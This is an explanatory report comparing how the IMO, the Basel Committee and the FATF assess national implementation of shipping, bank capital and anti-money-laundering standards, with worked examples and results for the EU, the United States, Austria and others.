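Suppose a rule requires the ventilation in a ship's machinery space to satisfy the flag state's administration. One flag state requires fans to replace the air thirty times an hour, and another accepts twenty. A third has never considered the matter and leaves it to whoever surveys the ship.

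The first two states both comply, although the same ship could fail under one flag and pass under the other. An auditor who thinks twenty is too low has no shared standard to cite. The third state is more awkward because its surveyors, even if their judgment is excellent, often work for a recognised organisation, which is then deciding what the government was supposed to decide.

Negotiators have good reasons to include such clauses. They cannot foresee every type of ship, and a government may accept a flexible rule when it would reject a precise one. But the clauses limit what an audit can establish. Auditors can check whether the administration has chosen a criterion, written it down, given it to its surveyors and kept records of what it approved. A state could do all of this with a lax criterion and receive no finding. The idea of a deviation is also of little use here, because a state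 can hardly depart from a standard it sets for itself.

In July 2026 the Sub-Committee agreed that a group of members would work by correspondence to draw up a comprehensive list of these clauses and others with equivalent wording, write guidance on them, and report to the next session in 2027, according to *IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments (III)* (2026), an account by the Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass). This work started only after the first compulsory cycle had finished. A list will not reduce any government's discretion, but if the guidance suggests common criteria, states may use their discretion in more similar ways, and auditors would at least have something to compare a state's choices with.

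At the same meeting, marine insurers and others asked whether the audits could be clearer and more consistent in how they examine the qualifications of inspectors who check foreign ships in port, and the state's oversight of them. InterManager reports that the Sub-Committee decided against changing the audit framework or its guidance for now, and favoured more training and technical help for states.

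### The second cycle

In December 2025, the IMO's Assembly adopted Resolution A.1211(34), which changes how the IMO will choose and conduct audits from July 2027. The reform took a long time. The IMO's Council considered a proposal for continuous monitoring in July 2019, drawing on the experience of similar programmes at other United Nations agencies. The pandemic disrupted the Council's meetings, and a working group did not start on the details until October 2023.

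Under the new mechanism, each state keeps three sets of information up to date on an online platform. The first is a "verification index", which records how far the state complies with each provision of the Code and what it has done about earlier shortcomings. The second is the comparison of national law with treaty duties, which the IMO calls a gap analysis. The third is a questionnaire about the state's institutions and procedures. The IMO will use this information to help decide when to audit a state and how thoroughly.

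The IMO has divided its members into five groups by the date of their last audit. Within each group, the states with the most unresolved shortcomings are audited first. The first group has 40 members, whose audits run from July 2027 to June 2029. Somalia is at the top of the list and Azerbaijan at the bottom, although the Secretary-General can change the order for practical reasons such as cyclones or religious holidays.

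This is a weaker form of risk-based planning than ICAO's, which takes account of how much aviation a state oversees. The IMO does not consider the size of a state's fleet when it schedules audits. Panama, which has one of the world's largest ship registers, is in the last group, so its next audit will not begin before July 2035.

The thoroughness of an audit depends on three percentages, which the auditors calculate six months beforehand:

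- Verification index: the share of the state's root-cause forms on which it has completed the corrective actions
- Gap analysis: the share of applicable treaty duties for which the state's information indicates compliance
- Questionnaire: the share of applicable questions to which the answers indicate compliance

If the average is at least 70%, the state qualifies for a limited audit. Otherwise it has a full one.

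Because the test averages three measures, a state with a poor record of completing corrective actions can still qualify if its other two scores are high. Suppose a state has completed the corrective actions on only 12 of its 40 forms (30%) but scores 90% on each of the other two measures. Its average is (30 + 90 + 90) ÷ 3, or exactly 70%, so it qualifies. The two high scores are based largely on information that the state supplied, which the auditors have reviewed but not yet checked on site.

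The IMO has some protection against this. Even a limited audit must cover Part 1 of the Code, and auditors can leave out a section of the other parts only if it has no unresolved finding or observation and both the gap analysis and the questionnaire indicate compliance. The state with 28 unfinished forms would therefore still face questions about many of its old problems. New problems are harder to catch, because if the auditors see signs of trouble in a section they had left out, the resolution lets them widen the audit only if the state agrees.

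The IMO will also publish a score for each audited state, called "effective implementation" like ICAO's. It is the average of the scores in nine areas, such as legislation, enforcement and accident investigation. In the IMO's sample chart, a state scores 58% overall, with 86% for accident investigation and 81% for enforcement arrangements, but only 20% for promulgating rules and regulations. As in aviation, the overall score doesn't show how widely results vary between areas.

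To deal with the poor follow-up in the first cycle, the IMO's Council will review reports on how individual states are carrying out their corrective action plans. All member states will also receive each state's progress report and the auditors' follow-up report. The IMO presents the Council's review mainly as a way to find struggling states and offer them help.

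## How does the Basel Committee grade national banking rules, and what has it found?

The Basel Committee tries to estimate how much each deviation from the shared standard matters, whereas ICAO gives every failed question the same weight and the IMO ranks problems by how often its auditors find them. The Committee can do this because its assessors can recalculate a bank's capital ratio as if the national rule had followed the standard.

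### Capital requirements and the assessment programme

A bank's capital, roughly its owners' money, absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A minimum capital requirement makes the bank hold capital worth at least a set percentage of its assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. If the minimum is 8%, a bank with €100 million of loans needs €8 million of capital when the loans' risk weight is 100%, and €4 million when it is 50%.

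A government can therefore weaken the requirement without changing the required percentage. It can lower a risk weight, leave some risks out of the calculation, or let banks count items that will not absorb losses as capital. The crisis of 2007–2009 showed that many banks had too little capital of adequate quality, according to *Bank Capital Reforms* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Basel Committee responded in 2010 with stricter standards known as Basel III.

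The Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, which began in 2012, covers timeliness, consistency and outcomes. For timeliness, members report which standards they have adopted, and the Committee publishes their answers on a colour-coded dashboard. For consistency, teams of officials from other members grade how closely a jurisdiction's rules match the Basel text. For outcomes, the Committee studies whether banks in different countries calculate their ratios the same way. It will not study outcomes under its latest standards until members have fully implemented them, so nearly all the results below concern consistency or timeliness.

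The consistency assessments do not cover the quality of supervision, so a country with excellent regulations and weak supervisors could get the top grade. Assessors also do not check whether banks follow the national rules.

### How assessors look for deviations

Under the Basel Committee handbook of November 2025, two assessors cover each area. One compares the national rules with the Basel standards line by line and flags anything that does not clearly comply. The other then reviews the flagged items and removes those where the wording differs but the result is the same. The national authorities receive the shortened list and can explain their rules or supply data.

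Assessors count only rules that are public and binding on banks. In the United States in 2014, the agencies had left some detailed Basel requirements to their bank examiners' work programmes, and these programmes were generally not public. The agencies argued that their examiners asked banks for much more than the text of the rules required. The assessors gave no credit for the work programmes, because outsiders could not see what they required.

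Assessors also ask for and record a country's reasons for deviating, but these do not affect the grade. Where the Basel standards leave a choice to national authorities, assessors describe the choice in the report but do not grade it. The IMO has a similar difficulty with treaty clauses that let the flag state decide what is satisfactory.

### How much a deviation matters

The team tests how each deviation affects financial stability and fair competition, using a sample of banks that together normally hold at least 60% of the assets of all banks subject to the standard. It concentrates on internationally active banks, for which the Committee wrote the standards.

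If it has enough data, the team calculates what each bank's ratio would have been under the Basel rule. Some deviations have no obvious numerical effect, such as a missing requirement on how a bank should manage its risk models. The team relies on judgment for these, considering how many banks the deviation affects and whether the provision is missing entirely or in part.

Assessors also consider whether a deviation that is harmless today has a reasonable chance of becoming significant within three years. In 2014 they found that US rules on banks' insurance subsidiaries could produce a lower capital requirement than the Basel standards. The effect at the time was small, because the subsidiaries' net assets averaged less than 0.3% of the parent groups' risk-weighted assets. But the assessors classed the deviation as potentially material because a large US bank might buy a large insurer, as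 had happened before.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the United States describes a deviation in the capital rules for securitisations (bonds backed by pools of loans) that banks held for trading. A bank may own some of these bonds (a long position) and have bet against others (a short position). The Basel standards required capital for the long positions plus capital for the short positions, but let banks use only the larger amount during a transitional period. The US rules made the transitional method permanent. If a bank's long positions called for $60 million of capital and its short positions for $40 million, the Basel requirement after the transition was $100 million and the US requirement was $60 million.

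At the most affected banks, the US rule reduced risk-weighted assets for market risk by 11% and raised the capital ratio by 23 basis points, or 0.23 percentage points. An imaginary bank shows how the two figures fit together:

| | Basel rule | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets for market risk | $20.5 billion | $18.25 billion |
| Other risk-weighted assets | $79.5 billion | $79.5 billion |
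| Capital ratio | 10.00% | 10.23% |

The bank's capital and its investments are identical in both columns, but under the US rule it appears slightly safer.

Across the sample, the effect on the capital ratio averaged only 6 basis points. The assessors still gave this part of the US rules the second-lowest grade and were concerned that the effect might grow. The handbook sets no numerical threshold for a material deviation, so the grade depends a good deal on the assessors' judgment, even when the effect is calculated precisely.

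### From deviations to a grade

The Committee uses four grades, both for components of the rules, such as market risk or disclosure, and for the rules overall:

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standards |

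Until October 2025, the grade "partially non-compliant" was called "materially non-compliant". The Committee says it changed the name for clarity, because readers could confuse the two lowest grades. The new name is also milder, since it no longer indicates that the deviations matter. A partial failure could be trivial, but the grade still means that the effect is significant.

To grade a component, assessors add up the effects of the deviations they can quantify and choose a provisional grade. They then consider the deviations they cannot quantify, which can lower the grade but never raise it. They follow the same steps for the overall grade, which should also be no more than one notch above the grade of the worst component. The handbook calls this limit a "soft expectation", and assessors can depart from it if they explain why.

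One bad component can therefore outweigh many good ones. In December 2014 the Committee published its assessments of the European Union and the United States, and the EU had more compliant components but the worse overall grade:

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |
| Compliant components | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant components | 4 | 4 |
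| Materially non-compliant components | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant components | 1 | 0 |

### The European Union in 2014

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the European Union covered the nine member states that then belonged to the Committee. Their banks held 45% of the world's banking assets. The assessors tested how the EU's deviations from the Basel standards affected 20 banks, using summary figures from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency. The agency withheld data on individual banks to protect their anonymity.

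The EU's rules on counterparty credit risk received the lowest grade. A bank's derivative contract with a customer can lose value if the customer's credit weakens. Basel III required banks to hold capital against this risk, called credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk. EU law exempted contracts with pension funds, many governments and public bodies, and certain non-financial companies. Data from the sample confirmed that the exemptions materially raised reported capital ratios.

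The rules for banks that use their own models to set risk weights were materially non-compliant, mainly because of two deviations, one of which concerned government debt. The Basel standards let these banks permanently keep the standard risk weights only for minor parts of their business, but EU law also let them do so for government debt. Much of that debt has a standard weight of zero, whereas a bank's model would typically give it a small positive weight. The assessors judged the effect on capital ratios significant at four banks and moderate at another.

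The other deviation was a discount for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. EU law multiplied the capital requirement for these loans by 0.7619, so a loan that needed €100,000 of capital under the Basel standards needed about €76,000. The effect was significant at three banks that used their own models and close to severe at two others that did so. The EU authorities described the discount as a response to local economic conditions, although it also applied to loans outside the EU. They planned to review it by 2017.

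In their formal reply, the EU authorities praised the assessors' rigour and accepted that the CVA exemptions were a material deviation under the agreed method. But the Committee had decided that September to make major changes to its CVA standard, and the EU authorities thought it hard to justify new legislation before knowing the outcome. On government debt, they said the European Banking Authority was due to issue guidelines by 2018 limiting the use of standard weights. In their view, this made the EU's treatment similar to the temporary exemptions that the Basel standards allowed.

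The assessors and the EU authorities disagreed more firmly about mortgages. Under the Basel standards, a home loan qualifies for a 35% risk weight if the property is worth substantially more than the loan. If a bank lent €90,000 against a house worth €100,000, EU law allowed it to apply the 35% weight to the first €80,000 and 100% to the remaining €10,000, for risk-weighted assets of €38,000. The assessors held that this was a single loan, which either had a sufficient margin of security or did not. The EU authorities replied that the first €80,000 was equally well protected whether or not the bank had lent more on top. Both positions seem reasonable. The assessors graded the deviation as material, with a moderate effect at five banks.

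The assessors and the EU authorities had a similar dispute over banks' stakes in insurance companies. The assessors relied on an FAQ answer that the Committee had issued in December 2011, six months after the European Commission drafted its proposal. The EU authorities objected that the answer added a requirement that was not in the standard. The 2025 handbook allows assessors to use such answers to clarify the Basel text, but not as the only basis for finding a deviation.

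The Committee had already found problems with the EU's draft rules in a preliminary assessment published in October 2012. According to Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*, the Committee judged them materially non-compliant in their treatment of risky assets such as low-rated government debt, and in the quality of capital they required. By 2014 the rules on the quality of capital had improved to "largely compliant", but the problem with government debt remained.

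The result looked worse because Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada had all received the top grade by then, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued that better compliance was in the EU's own long-term interest. The comparison is reasonable as a ranking of rulebooks, but the grades do not show that banks in the six countries were better supervised or had more capital.

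### The United States in 2014

The US assessment used data on 15 large banks, which together held nearly all of the US banking system's foreign business. The rules on securitisation were materially non-compliant, as were the standard rules for market risk, which included the treatment of long and short positions described above.

The Basel standards based the risk weight of a securitisation on its credit rating. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US reform law passed after the crisis, prohibits bank regulations from relying on credit ratings, so the US agencies used their own formula. Outside the trading book, the formula was stricter than the Basel standards on average. It raised risk-weighted assets for securitisations by 14.5% across nine sample banks, which lowered their capital ratios by an average of 6 basis points. But at three banks it reduced those risk-weighted assets by more than 30%, and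 at one of them by 52%.

The US agencies accepted the securitisation grade but did not fully agree with it. They argued that their formula was stricter on average and consistent with the international goal of relying less on credit ratings. They also noted that the Committee was revising its standard along similar lines. The assessors themselves expected the revised standard to include a version of the US formula, even though the United States had failed the component for using it.

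On market risk, the agencies replied that they had kept the transitional method because they expected the Committee to finish its own revision sooner. The authorities therefore defended three of the four components that failed in 2014 in much the same way, by saying that the Committee was about to change the standard. Assessors have to apply the standard in force, since otherwise a country could ignore any standard under review. But a government has little reason to change its law twice in a few years, and assessments against a standard that is about to change may have little influence.

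According to Reuters (2014), the Committee said the United States got the better grade because its deviations had a limited effect on financial stability and gave US banks no big competitive advantage. The assessors also took into account amendments that US agencies proposed in November 2014, shortly before publication, to their rules for banks' own credit-risk models. The assessors said they would have graded that component more severely without the proposal. Under the 2025 handbook, a rule counts only if it is final by the cut-off date.

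### When national rules are stricter

Assessors list a country's stricter rules in an annex, but they are not allowed to use a strict rule in one area to offset a deviation in another. The EU had gone beyond the standards on capital buffers, on which companies in a banking group the rules covered, and on when banks could count property as collateral. Assessors did not count these stricter rules toward the EU's grade, or the fact that most major EU banks held far more capital than the minimum.

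A country can require more capital overall than the Basel standards do and still get a poor grade, which is the obvious complaint about the grading. The best example is the US securitisation rules, which the assessors failed even though they agreed the rules were stricter on average.

The Committee's stated reason is that its standards are minimums. A country may exceed one, but it still has to meet the others. The 2014 assessments suggest more practical reasons. An average can hide the banks that benefit most, such as one whose risk-weighted assets for securitisations fell by 52%. Those banks may also be the most heavily involved in the business the rule covers, which would make the rule matter most for them.

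An average can also change as banks change what they hold. The assessors of the US rules warned that low capital requirements for certain products could encourage banks to hold more of them. A strict rule on mortgages would then do little to offset a lax rule on derivatives, because banks could move from mortgages into derivatives. The assessors were also unsure whether the US securitisation formula would be as strict for newer securitisations as for those the agencies had tested it on. The formula produced higher risk weights when more borrowers fell behind on their loans, and the tests used securitisations from 2005 and 2006, many of which did badly.

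The US agencies' claim about averages was also incomplete. For securitisations in the trading book, the US approach lowered risk-weighted assets for market risk by an average of 9.1%. In one case it changed the capital ratio by 78.9 basis points, more than three times the largest effect from the rule on long and short positions.

These are good reasons not to offset deviations, and offsetting would probably also turn every assessment into a negotiation about how much credit each strict rule deserved. The drawback is that the grade does not show whether a country requires its banks to hold more or less capital than the Basel standards do. Assessors calculate only the effect of the deviations. They do not have to measure the effect of the stricter rules, and authorities do not have to supply data for it. A country with a poor grade has significant gaps in its rules, but the rules may still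 be strict as a whole.

The assessors allow a narrow exception. In 2014, a stricter rule could count if it fully and directly addressed the gap. The assessors took a similar approach to the US minimum capital requirement for banks using their own models. It was calculated differently from the Basel minimum, but they graded it as compliant because they accepted that it would almost always require at least as much capital. The two rules addressed the same risk, so the assessors could compare their results directly.

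### The United Kingdom and the new assessments

The United Kingdom was one of the nine EU countries in the 2014 assessment. Its first separate results came in December 2025, when the Committee found it largely compliant with two standards, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). One, the net stable funding ratio, requires banks to finance long-term assets with money that creditors are unlikely to withdraw suddenly. The other, the large exposures framework, limits how much a bank can lose if one borrower or a group of connected borrowers fails.

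The UK assessments completed a round that began in 2018. The round covered every member except Russia, according to the Basel Committee's list of reports. The Committee has since started assessing national rules against its leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without weighting them by risk, and against the final Basel III rules for risk-weighted assets, which it published between 2017 and 2020.

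The first leverage ratio assessments appeared in October 2026 for jurisdictions including Australia, Japan, Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Assessments of China, the European Union and the United States are due in the second quarter of 2027, according to the Basel Committee (2026). A single team of about four assessors and a leader normally covers several jurisdictions at once, which should make the grades easier to compare.

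The assessments of risk-weighted assets will take much longer. Hong Kong's is due by the end of 2026, but those of the European Union and the United States are not due until the second quarter of 2029, more than eleven years after the Committee published the main revisions. The last three, on Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye, are due in 2030. The Committee will not examine the definition of capital again in these assessments, because it did so between 2012 and 2016. It will only refer readers to the earlier reports where old deviations could still affect banks' ratios.

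### Adoption of the final Basel III rules

Members had agreed to implement the final Basel III rules from 1 January 2023, with a five-year phase-in for some elements. By 30 September 2026, three-quarters of members had published rules adopting all the standards due on that date, and 47% had put all those standards into effect.

Progress varies by standard. The credit risk and operational risk standards are in force in about 85% of jurisdictions, as is the output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. The CVA standard is in force in nearly 70%, and the market risk standard in more than 40%. Most jurisdictions that have not finished evidently still lack the market risk standard.

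These percentages count each jurisdiction equally, whatever the size of its banks, so the United States has the same weight as Argentina. They leave out Russia, which has not updated its information since September 2021, and apparently count the European Union as one member, so 47% is probably nine out of 19. Members also report the figures themselves, and a country that adopts an altered version of a standard can count as having adopted it until assessors compare its rules with the standard.

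The Committee expects implementation to be nearly complete by the first half of 2027, since almost all members have announced dates no later than April 2027. The most important doubt is about the United States. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, that the US proposal had no implementation deadline. They expected banks' risk teams to struggle to get the resources to start work without one.

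Under the 2025 handbook, the Committee will list a member as non-compliant by default if it has not published final rules for every applicable component of the risk-weighted assets standards by 1 January 2028. Once the member publishes its rules, the grade changes to "to be determined" until assessors have examined them. A member that is five years late can therefore remove the worst grade by publishing rules, before anyone has compared them with the standard.

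## How does the FATF evaluate controls on money laundering, and what has it found?

Unlike the Basel Committee, the FATF grades results as well as rules, and the two sets of grades often differ. A country can have nearly all the laws the FATF wants while its police and prosecutors do little to enforce them.

### Forty Recommendations and nine regional bodies

Money laundering means making criminal money look legitimate. A drug dealer might buy a flat through a company registered in a friend's name and later sell the flat, so that the money appears to come from the sale.

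The FATF's forty Recommendations are meant to make this harder at each step. Countries must make laundering a crime, and banks must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Many of these duties also apply to lawyers, accountants and estate agents, who may handle the purchase of the flat. Authorities must be able to find out who really owns or controls a company (its "beneficial owner").

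The FATF has 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023 (FATF, 2026). Nine regional bodies extend the Recommendations to the rest of a network of 205 jurisdictions, according to the FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026). One of these bodies, the Council of Europe committee MONEYVAL, evaluates countries such as Latvia and Serbia. The FATF and a regional body sometimes jointly evaluate a country that belongs to both. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank can also carry out evaluations.

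### Two sets of ratings

Every mutual evaluation produces 40 ratings for technical compliance, one for each Recommendation. It also produces 11 ratings for effectiveness, one for each "immediate outcome", meaning a goal that a working system should reach. A review by the FATF (2022) sets out the two scales:

| Technical compliance | Shortcomings | Effectiveness | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
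| Compliant | None | High | Minor |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Fundamental |

The FATF treats the top two ratings on each scale as satisfactory. The "moderate" rating for effectiveness is a little misleading, because a country that receives it needs major improvements. The pass mark is lower for effectiveness than for law, since a country that needs moderate improvements in practice passes the outcome, while one with moderate shortcomings in its law fails the Recommendation. Even so, countries do far worse on effectiveness than on law.

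In the current round of evaluations, the 11 outcomes are roughly as follows:

1. Authorities understand the country's risks and coordinate their response.
2. They cooperate with other countries.
3. Banks and other financial businesses take precautions, and supervisors check them.
4. Lawyers, estate agents and other non-financial businesses do the same.
5. Criminals cannot hide behind companies and trusts, and authorities can find out who owns them.
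6. Investigators use financial intelligence, such as banks' reports of suspicious transactions.
7. Authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering.
8. They take criminals' assets away from them.
9. They investigate and prosecute the financing of terrorism.
10. They stop terrorists from raising and moving money.
11. They stop money from reaching people and organisations under sanctions for weapons proliferation.

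In the previous round, the third outcome covered the supervision of all these businesses, and the fourth covered the businesses' own precautions. Ratings for these two outcomes therefore cannot be compared between rounds.

### From evidence to a rating

Assessors rate effectiveness by answering questions that the FATF calls core issues. For the first outcome, they ask how well the authorities understand the risks and whether national policies address them. They also ask whether each agency's work follows those policies, whether the agencies cooperate, and whether private businesses know what the authorities have concluded about the risks.

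The main document is usually a national risk assessment, in which the government sets out where dirty money comes from and how criminals move it. Under the FATF (2022) methodology, assessors start from this document but must not accept it uncritically. They compare it with other credible sources and consider factors such as local crime, cross-border money flows and the use of cash. If they disagree with the government about the main risks, they explain why in their report and use their own view for the rest of the evaluation.

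Suppose a country's risk assessment identifies corruption as its largest source of dirty money. The finance ministry, the police and the tax office all describe the country's risks to the assessors in the same way, and the banks have received copies of the assessment. But the government finished it only four months before the assessors' visit, and the police have not moved any detectives to corruption cases and still spend most of their time on small frauds. The assessors would probably find that the country understands its risks but has done little about them. If they concluded that it needed major improvements, they would rate the outcome moderate.

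ICAO would have turned the same answers into a percentage. The FATF has no formula for this, so the rating depends on how much weight the assessors give each answer. They can give the idle detectives more weight than the well-distributed document, but another team might weigh the two differently.

Many real countries, like the imaginary one, finish their risk assessment shortly before the assessors visit. The FATF examined 59 evaluations for its 2022 review and found that 91% of the countries had carried out a risk assessment before the visit. For more than half of all the countries it was their first, and nearly two-thirds had finished theirs within a year of the visit. The FATF attributes many of the low ratings to governments not having had time to act on what they had learned. Some of them would probably not have written a risk assessment without an evaluation coming.

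### The burden of proof

It makes practical sense to require a country to prove to the FATF's other members that its system is effective. The country's authorities hold the case files and statistics, and the assessors visit only briefly. Their 2026 visit to the United States lasted less than three weeks. If the assessors had to prove failure, a government could protect its rating by keeping poor records.

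The disadvantage is that a country may do good work but be unable to document it. Recommendation 33 requires countries to keep statistics on their systems, and in the 2022 review, 29% of the assessed countries that were not FATF members received an unsatisfactory rating for it. Missing statistics may partly explain some of these countries' low effectiveness ratings.

### A shorter cycle and a dated roadmap

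The FATF revised its methodology in 2022 and began a new round of evaluations under it in 2024. The regional bodies switch to the new methodology as they finish their previous rounds. The new round lasts six years, whereas earlier rounds took ten years on average, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*.

Under the revised procedures of the FATF (2022), the order of evaluations now depends on the time since a country's last evaluation, its risks, and the size of its economy and financial sector. A large financial centre can therefore be evaluated early, unlike a large ship registry under the IMO's new schedule.

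Assessors also give more weight to a country's major risks. The FATF wants them to look beyond lower-risk areas, where it is easier to open investigations and win convictions. They must classify each part of the private sector as highly, moderately or less important and explain why. A gap in casino supervision should count for more in a gambling centre than in a country with two small casinos.

The third change concerns follow-up. In the previous round, the FATF could raise a country's technical compliance ratings when it passed new laws, but it left the effectiveness ratings unchanged until the next full evaluation. Ratings published by the FATF (2025) show that Australia had satisfactory ratings for 24 Recommendations in April 2015 and 30 in March 2024. It had satisfactory ratings for five of the 11 outcomes at both dates, because nobody had reassessed effectiveness. A government could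 therefore improve its ratings between evaluations only by changing its laws.

Countries now receive a "Roadmap of Key Recommended Actions" to make their systems more effective, and have three years to complete it. The roadmap resembles the corrective action plans in aviation and shipping, except that the state does not write it. A country that fails to act will automatically face further measures, which may include a public statement of concern. The FATF (2025) adopted its first two reports of the round, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025, so the first deadlines should fall around the end of 2028. It is too early to know whether roadmaps work better than the old follow-up process.

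### The 2022 review

The FATF's review covered 120 of the 205 jurisdictions, all evaluated since 2013. Its main finding was that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the forty Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012.

A note to the FATF's own chart indicates that the 76% is not really a share of countries. It appears to be the average share of Recommendations on which countries had one of the top two ratings:

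| | Satisfactory technical compliance | Satisfactory effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |

On this reading, the average country had satisfactory ratings for about 30 of the 40 Recommendations but only two of the 11 outcomes. Even the FATF's members, which include most of the world's largest financial centres, averaged satisfactory ratings on fewer than five outcomes.

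The 36% figure for 2012 presumably comes from evaluations against an earlier version of the Recommendations, because the FATF adopted the present version in February of that year. This makes the comparison inexact, but the rise is so large that the change of standard is unlikely to explain all of it.

The gap between laws and results was wide in most areas. About half of the countries (52%) had adequate laws on the ownership of companies and trusts, but only 9% effectively kept criminals from misusing them. Just 10% had effective supervision. In 97% of countries, private businesses' precautions had low or moderate effectiveness, and small financial firms, lawyers and estate agents did particularly badly. Most countries rarely investigated or prosecuted complex laundering cases, and authorities recovered a tiny fraction of the proceeds of crime.

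However, the FATF's way of counting exaggerates the gap, because the technical compliance figures include upgrades from follow-up reports, while the effectiveness figures all date from the original evaluations.

The ratings on risk show how much difference this can make. After follow-up, 75% of countries had a satisfactory rating for Recommendation 1, which requires them to assess their risks and respond to them. The FATF's percentages imply that about 41 of the 120 countries, or 34%, had passed the matching outcome (the first), which leaves a gap of 41 percentage points. But only 51% of countries had passed Recommendation 1 at the time of their original evaluations, so the gap then was 17 points. Some of the countries that later improved their laws must also have improved their practice, but the review could not show it.

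The FATF concluded that many countries still took a "tick box" approach, adopting laws without paying attention to results. This is plausible, but the old follow-up process rewarded countries for taking that approach.

### The first ratings of the new round

By 26 May 2026 the FATF (2026) had published ratings for seven countries under the new methodology. These are the results for the first six outcomes:

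| | 1. Risk | 2. Foreign cooperation | 3. Financial sector | 4. Non-financial sector | 5. Ownership | 6. Financial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Belgium | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Italy | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
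| Latvia | High | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | High | High |
| Malaysia | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
| Serbia | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate |
| Singapore | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial |

Of the 42 ratings, 24 are satisfactory (57%) and none is low. The satisfactory share is much higher than the 21% in the 2022 review, but the table covers only seven countries, which are not a representative group, and it leaves out the outcomes on prosecution and confiscation. Latvia and Serbia, which belong only to a regional body, both did better than Belgium, a member of the FATF.

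The clearest pattern is that countries did better on the financial sector than on other sectors. Six of the seven passed for banks and other financial businesses, but only Singapore passed for lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses. A country may have many thousands of small law firms and estate agencies, without the decades of experience with supervisors that its few dozen banks have.

The list has grown since May. The FATF (2026) adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June, and the Canadian one is now public.

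### Austria's laws and results

Austria had strong laws but weak results in the previous round. After a 2016 evaluation and a 2018 follow-up, it had satisfactory ratings for 36 of the 40 Recommendations, 18 of them at the top grade. It passed only three of the 11 outcomes.

Austria's two low ratings were for the use of financial intelligence and for the investigation and prosecution of money laundering. It had satisfactory ratings for its criminal offence of money laundering, for the unit that receives banks' reports, and for the duties and powers of its investigators. Austria therefore had adequate laws and powers in these areas, but the assessors were not satisfied that the authorities were using them to much effect.

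Austria's compliance was unsatisfactory on four Recommendations, including the one on statistics. Because Austria had to prove that its controls were effective, poor statistics may also have hurt its results in other parts of the evaluation.

The International Monetary Fund led the new evaluation, which the FATF adopted in February 2026 (FATF 2026). Austria's rating for financial intelligence rose from low to moderate, which is still a failing grade. Its rating for company ownership rose from moderate to high, but its rating for cooperation with other countries fell from substantial to moderate. Its rating for understanding its risks and coordinating its response remained moderate. Some of these changes may reflect the new methodology or a different evaluation team rather than changes in Austria. Even so, Austria was failing four of the first six outcomes in 2026, although it had nearly all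 the required laws in 2018.

### The United States in 2026

The plenary of October 2026 adopted a report on the United States, which the FATF published on 1 December. (The same meeting removed four countries from the FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.)

The United States did slightly better on results than on laws. It passed nine of the 11 outcomes (82%) and 30 of the 40 Recommendations (75%), according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a commentary that quotes the report at length. The FATF praised its law enforcement, asset recovery and supervision of the main financial sector. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) also reported that the FATF found the system mature and highly capable, apart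 from gaps on company ownership and non-financial professions.

Both gaps produced a low rating. Lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies and trusts have no comprehensive duties to guard against money laundering.

FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) rated the United States non-compliant with Recommendation 24, on the ownership of companies, and rated its effectiveness on ownership as low. The Corporate Transparency Act became law in January 2021, and from January 2024 companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the financial crime unit of the US Treasury. In response, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24 two steps to "largely compliant".

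In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners, though about 15 million had already done so. Foreign companies registered in the United States still had to report, but they could leave out their American owners. The original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, and the FATF's report estimates that the narrower one applies to 11,667 foreign companies a year. By 2026 the US rating on Recommendation 24 had fallen back to "partially compliant".

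| | 2016 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance on company ownership | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
| Effectiveness on ownership | Low | Not assessed | Low |

The compliance rating rose and fell as the text of the rules changed. Anyone who looked only at the 2024 upgrade would have thought the United States had largely solved the problem.

The assessors accepted that American investigators can identify a company's owners in complex cases. But the information was scattered and slow to obtain, which made it hard to look systematically for companies involved in fraud, drug trafficking or the evasion of sanctions. The assessors also placed the burden of proof on the United States, which "did not demonstrate" that the narrower rule was still in proportion to the risks from companies.

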